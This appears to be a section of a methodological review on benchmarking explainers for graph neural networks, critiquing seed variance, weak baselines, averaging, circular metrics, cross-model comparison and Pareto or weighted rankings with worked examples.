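A single run can rank two explainers in the wrong order. Proszewska and Siddharth measured how well explanations of a GIN model overlapped with the planted motifs in BA-2Motifs. Integrated Gradients scored 0.50 ± 0.10, and a method based on Shapley values scored 0.41 ± 0.13. If these ranges are standard deviations between independent runs, comparing one run of each method would reverse the order about three times in ten.

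The usual remedy is to repeat the experiment with several seeds. Amara and colleagues used five. Verma and colleagues compared their method's lead over SubgraphX with the variation between seeds, and so called its lead on one protein dataset only suggestive.

A high stability score doesn't make repeated runs unnecessary. Nerini and colleagues ran each explainer repeatedly on the same input and scored each pair of results:

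stability = 1 − ½ × ‖a − b‖

Here a and b are the two sets of weights, rescaled to length 1. GNNExplainer's edge weights had nearly perfect stability scores, between 0.96 and 0.99, but Di Mauro and colleagues found that rerunning it often gave a very different ranking. This can happen when the weights are close together. If one run gives three edges weights of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, and the next gives them 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, the ranking has reversed but the stability is 0.97.

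### Missing or misleading baselines

The malware dataset contains 2,146 malicious programs and 510 harmless ones. If the test set has the same mix, a model that always answers "malicious" is right 81% of the time, so a subgraph that gives 80% accuracy may contain no useful evidence. The study doesn't include randomly chosen edges as a baseline. Methods that ignore the model, such as PageRank or edge betweenness, would also be worth including.

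Nerini and colleagues build a random baseline into a metric called pertinence. They remove edges in the explainer's order, then in many random orders, and count how often the explainer's order has lowered the model's output further. They treat 0.5 as the random level and advise rejecting explanations that score below it. However, ties count against the explainer. If two orders tie at 40% of the steps, a random order has an expected score of only 0.30. GraphMask scored 0.31 on link classification, so it may have been no worse than random. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge the problem with ties but leave the correction to future work. Scoring random orders with the same formula would give the true baseline.

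Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, found another weak choice of baselines. Several recent counterfactual explainers can add or remove edges to change a prediction, but their developers had tested them mainly against methods that can only remove edges and so can't find a solution that requires a new one.

Villia and colleagues add a much stronger baseline for whole-graph predictions, which tries every combination of up to two removals and two additions until the prediction changes. For a graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges, that is about 12 million combinations. They omit a random baseline for predictions about single nodes because random edits near a node often change its prediction, which makes the baseline less informative. But that is a good reason to include one, because an explainer's success means little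 if random edits often succeed too.

### Averages over unlike cases

Saliency had the highest average score on Amara and colleagues' real datasets. But when the aim was to explain the model, it scored lower on three of them than Occlusion, which removes one edge at a time and measures the effect. Someone with data like those three who relied on the average would choose the wrong explainer.

An average across datasets may not describe any of them. Nerini and colleagues count how many changes it takes to alter a prediction, making the changes in the explainer's order and stopping at 100. When the task was to predict a number for each link, Input × Gradient needed 47.9 feature changes on average, with a standard deviation of 52.7. Because the count stops at 100, a spread this large means that some results were far below the average and others far above it. Separate results for each dataset would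 show these differences.

Explainers' scores can also be averages over different graphs. Suppose one counterfactual explainer succeeds only on the 40 easiest graphs out of 100, with two edits each. Another matches it on those and also solves the other 60, with six edits each. The second explainer is better, but it looks worse because its average is 4.4 edits against 2. Villia and colleagues therefore measure how often each explainer finds any solution. *Explaining the Explainers* has a related weakness. It discards explanations with nearly uniform weights separately for each explainer, so if an explainer produces them on hard graphs, its score excludes those failures. It would help to compare explainers on the graphs that all of them handled and to report how many there were.

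### Scoring an explainer on its own objective

A comparison is circular if an explainer optimises the same quantity that is later used to rank it. Verma and colleagues' method searches for subgraphs with a high fidelity score and is then compared on that score with SubgraphX, which maximises a Shapley value instead. Their method scored higher on MUTAG at every explanation size, which shows that its search works, but not that its explanations would be better by another standard. If graphs unlike the training data get high fidelity scores, the search will tend to find them.

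The malware study combines its two best explainers into a method called RankFusion. When the two disagree strongly about an edge, RankFusion uses the rank from the explainer that gave higher accuracy at that explanation size. RankFusion then beats both explainers on accuracy by a modest margin. If both steps measured accuracy on the same programs, part of that margin could be due to chance, because RankFusion would favour whichever explainer happened to do better on those programs.

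In each experiment, Proszewska and Siddharth choose whichever of nine cut-offs gives the best overlap with the correct explanation or, if no correct explanation is available, the best total for sufficiency and necessity. They also report these scores. Choosing settings on one set of graphs and scoring on another would remove the advantage of tuning to the reported scores. Including a metric that no competitor optimised would help with the wider problem of ranking explainers on scores they optimise.

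A user survey can favour the method of the researchers who run it, even if they are honest. PaGE-Link and KGExplainer each chose the rival methods, the examples, the question and how the explanations were drawn for their own surveys, and each paper's own method won. An independent team could run the survey, or the researchers could publish these choices before collecting answers.

### Comparing explanations of different models

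Most comparisons apply several explainers to one model, but developers of GNNs with built-in explanations also need to compare models. Proszewska and Siddharth argue that scores based on the size of a change in output are unreliable for this. Suppose removing an explanation lowers one model's probability from 0.99 to 0.10 and another's from 0.60 to 0.40. Both predictions change, but Fidelity+ is 0.89 for the first model and 0.20 for the second. The difference may only reflect how confident each model tends to be.

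The AIM framework has ten metrics and deliberately gives no overall score. Two measure overlap with known answers, five test explanations of single predictions, and three test the general patterns that some models learn. AIM tests sufficiency by keeping the explanation and a random half of the other nodes, then checking whether the predicted class stays the same. It tests necessity by removing the explanation and a random half of the other nodes, then checking whether the class changes.

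Counting how often the predicted class changes removes the problem of confidence, but other differences between models still affect the scores. A model whose predictions change easily will score well on necessity whatever the explanation contains, especially when half the other nodes are removed too. Testing random explanations on each model would show how much of its score comes from how easily its predictions change.

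AIM exposed a weakness that a test of single explanations would miss. Some of the models use learned patterns to explain their predictions, but altering those patterns often barely changed the explanations of individual predictions. These models may therefore make little use of the patterns.

The same experiments show that a ranking of explainers may not carry over to another model. On BA-2Motifs, Integrated Gradients matched the motifs better than GNNExplainer when explaining GIN (0.50 against 0.25), but worse when explaining the team's own model, XGKN (0.10 against 0.16). The circularity problem recurs with XGKN, since the team designed it in response to AIM's results and then used AIM to show that it was better.

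### No winner on every metric

Nerini and colleagues compared eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. They present the results as Pareto fronts. One explainer dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of explainers that no other explainer dominates. These are the average results for classifying links:

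| Explainer | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Edge removals needed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.87 | 0.83 | 50.9 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.84 | 48.7 | 0.73 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.76 | 0.54 | 63.3 | 1.75 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.60 | 0.58 | 63.9 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.81 | 51.3 | 0.02 |
| Deconvolution | 0.56 | 0.81 | 50.7 | 0.02 |
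| Saliency | 0.51 | 0.63 | 55.4 | 0.02 |
| GraphMask | 0.31 | 0.31 | 82.9 | 12.43 |

Higher is better for pertinence, and lower is better in the last two columns. On pertinence and time alone, the front contains only Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Adding the number of removals brings in Deconvolution, because it needs 0.2 fewer removals than Input × Gradient and is faster than Integrated Gradients. That 0.2 difference is probably noise, and Deconvolution's feature pertinence is only 0.56. Liu and colleagues warn that an individual explanation on the front can likewise be excellent on one measure but too poor on the other to be useful. They choose among the candidates by combining each one's ranks on the two measures.

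*Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations* (2025) compares whole sets of explanations on several measures at once. It takes its reference points from the best subgraphs that any of the explainers found, so adding an explainer can change the scores of the others.

No explainer won on everything, but Nerini and colleagues recommend Input × Gradient as the default. Their results support that choice among the eight explainers they compared. They excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX because they required every explainer to have an open-source licence, handle all the tasks, and score both edges and features. They acknowledge that these requirements bias the selection. Their software is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily add the missing methods.

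The number of changes needed to alter a prediction is meant to reflect how much mental effort an explanation takes. Nerini and colleagues stop at 100 changes because they think nobody could usefully inspect more, and Amara and colleagues usually keep ten edges for much the same reason, but neither team tested its limit on people.

### Letting users choose the weights

Verma and colleagues let users decide how much each quality matters. Their explainer looks for the subgraph with the highest value of:

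w_f × fidelity + w_i × interpretability + w_s × stability

The three weights add up to 1. Interpretability here means containing motifs from a list the user supplies, with more credit for motifs that are common in the predicted class. A formula calculates this score without human judgement. The stability score is partly calculated from the other two scores, so changing one weight can affect more than one quality.

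Suppose there are three possible explanations, and the user gives stability no weight:

| Explanation | Fidelity | Interpretability | Total if w_f = 0.5 | Total if w_f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Z | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Y wins if fidelity gets less than two thirds of the weight, and X wins if it gets more. Z never wins, although neither X nor Y dominates it and a user might well prefer it as a compromise. Any weighted sum can exclude compromises in this way. Verma and colleagues also rescale fidelity and interpretability by different constants for each dataset before weighting them, so a weight of 0.5 may not mean the same thing on two datasets.

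### A single ranking or a profile of scores?

A single ranking makes it convenient to pick an explainer, but if it combines several metrics, it depends on somebody's decision about how much each one matters. A fraud investigator may need an explanation within a tenth of a second, while an auditor can wait an hour for a more faithful one. A profile, which reports each metric separately, lets both choose by their own requirements. In the link results above, the investigator's time limit rules out Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer and GraphMask.

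Profiles can also mislead, because with ten metrics almost any new method will score best on at least one, and its authors can put that result in the abstract. They should name the most important metric before running the comparison, then report every metric, with its uncertainty, for each dataset. None of the metrics in the link results involves human judgement, so a profile meant for people also needs human ratings or task results.

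Some rankings don't depend on the weights. In those link results, Input × Gradient dominates Saliency, so it ranks higher however a user weights the metrics, as long as the averages are reliable. Whether it ranks above Integrated Gradients depends on whether small gains in pertinence and compactness justify waiting 36 times as long.
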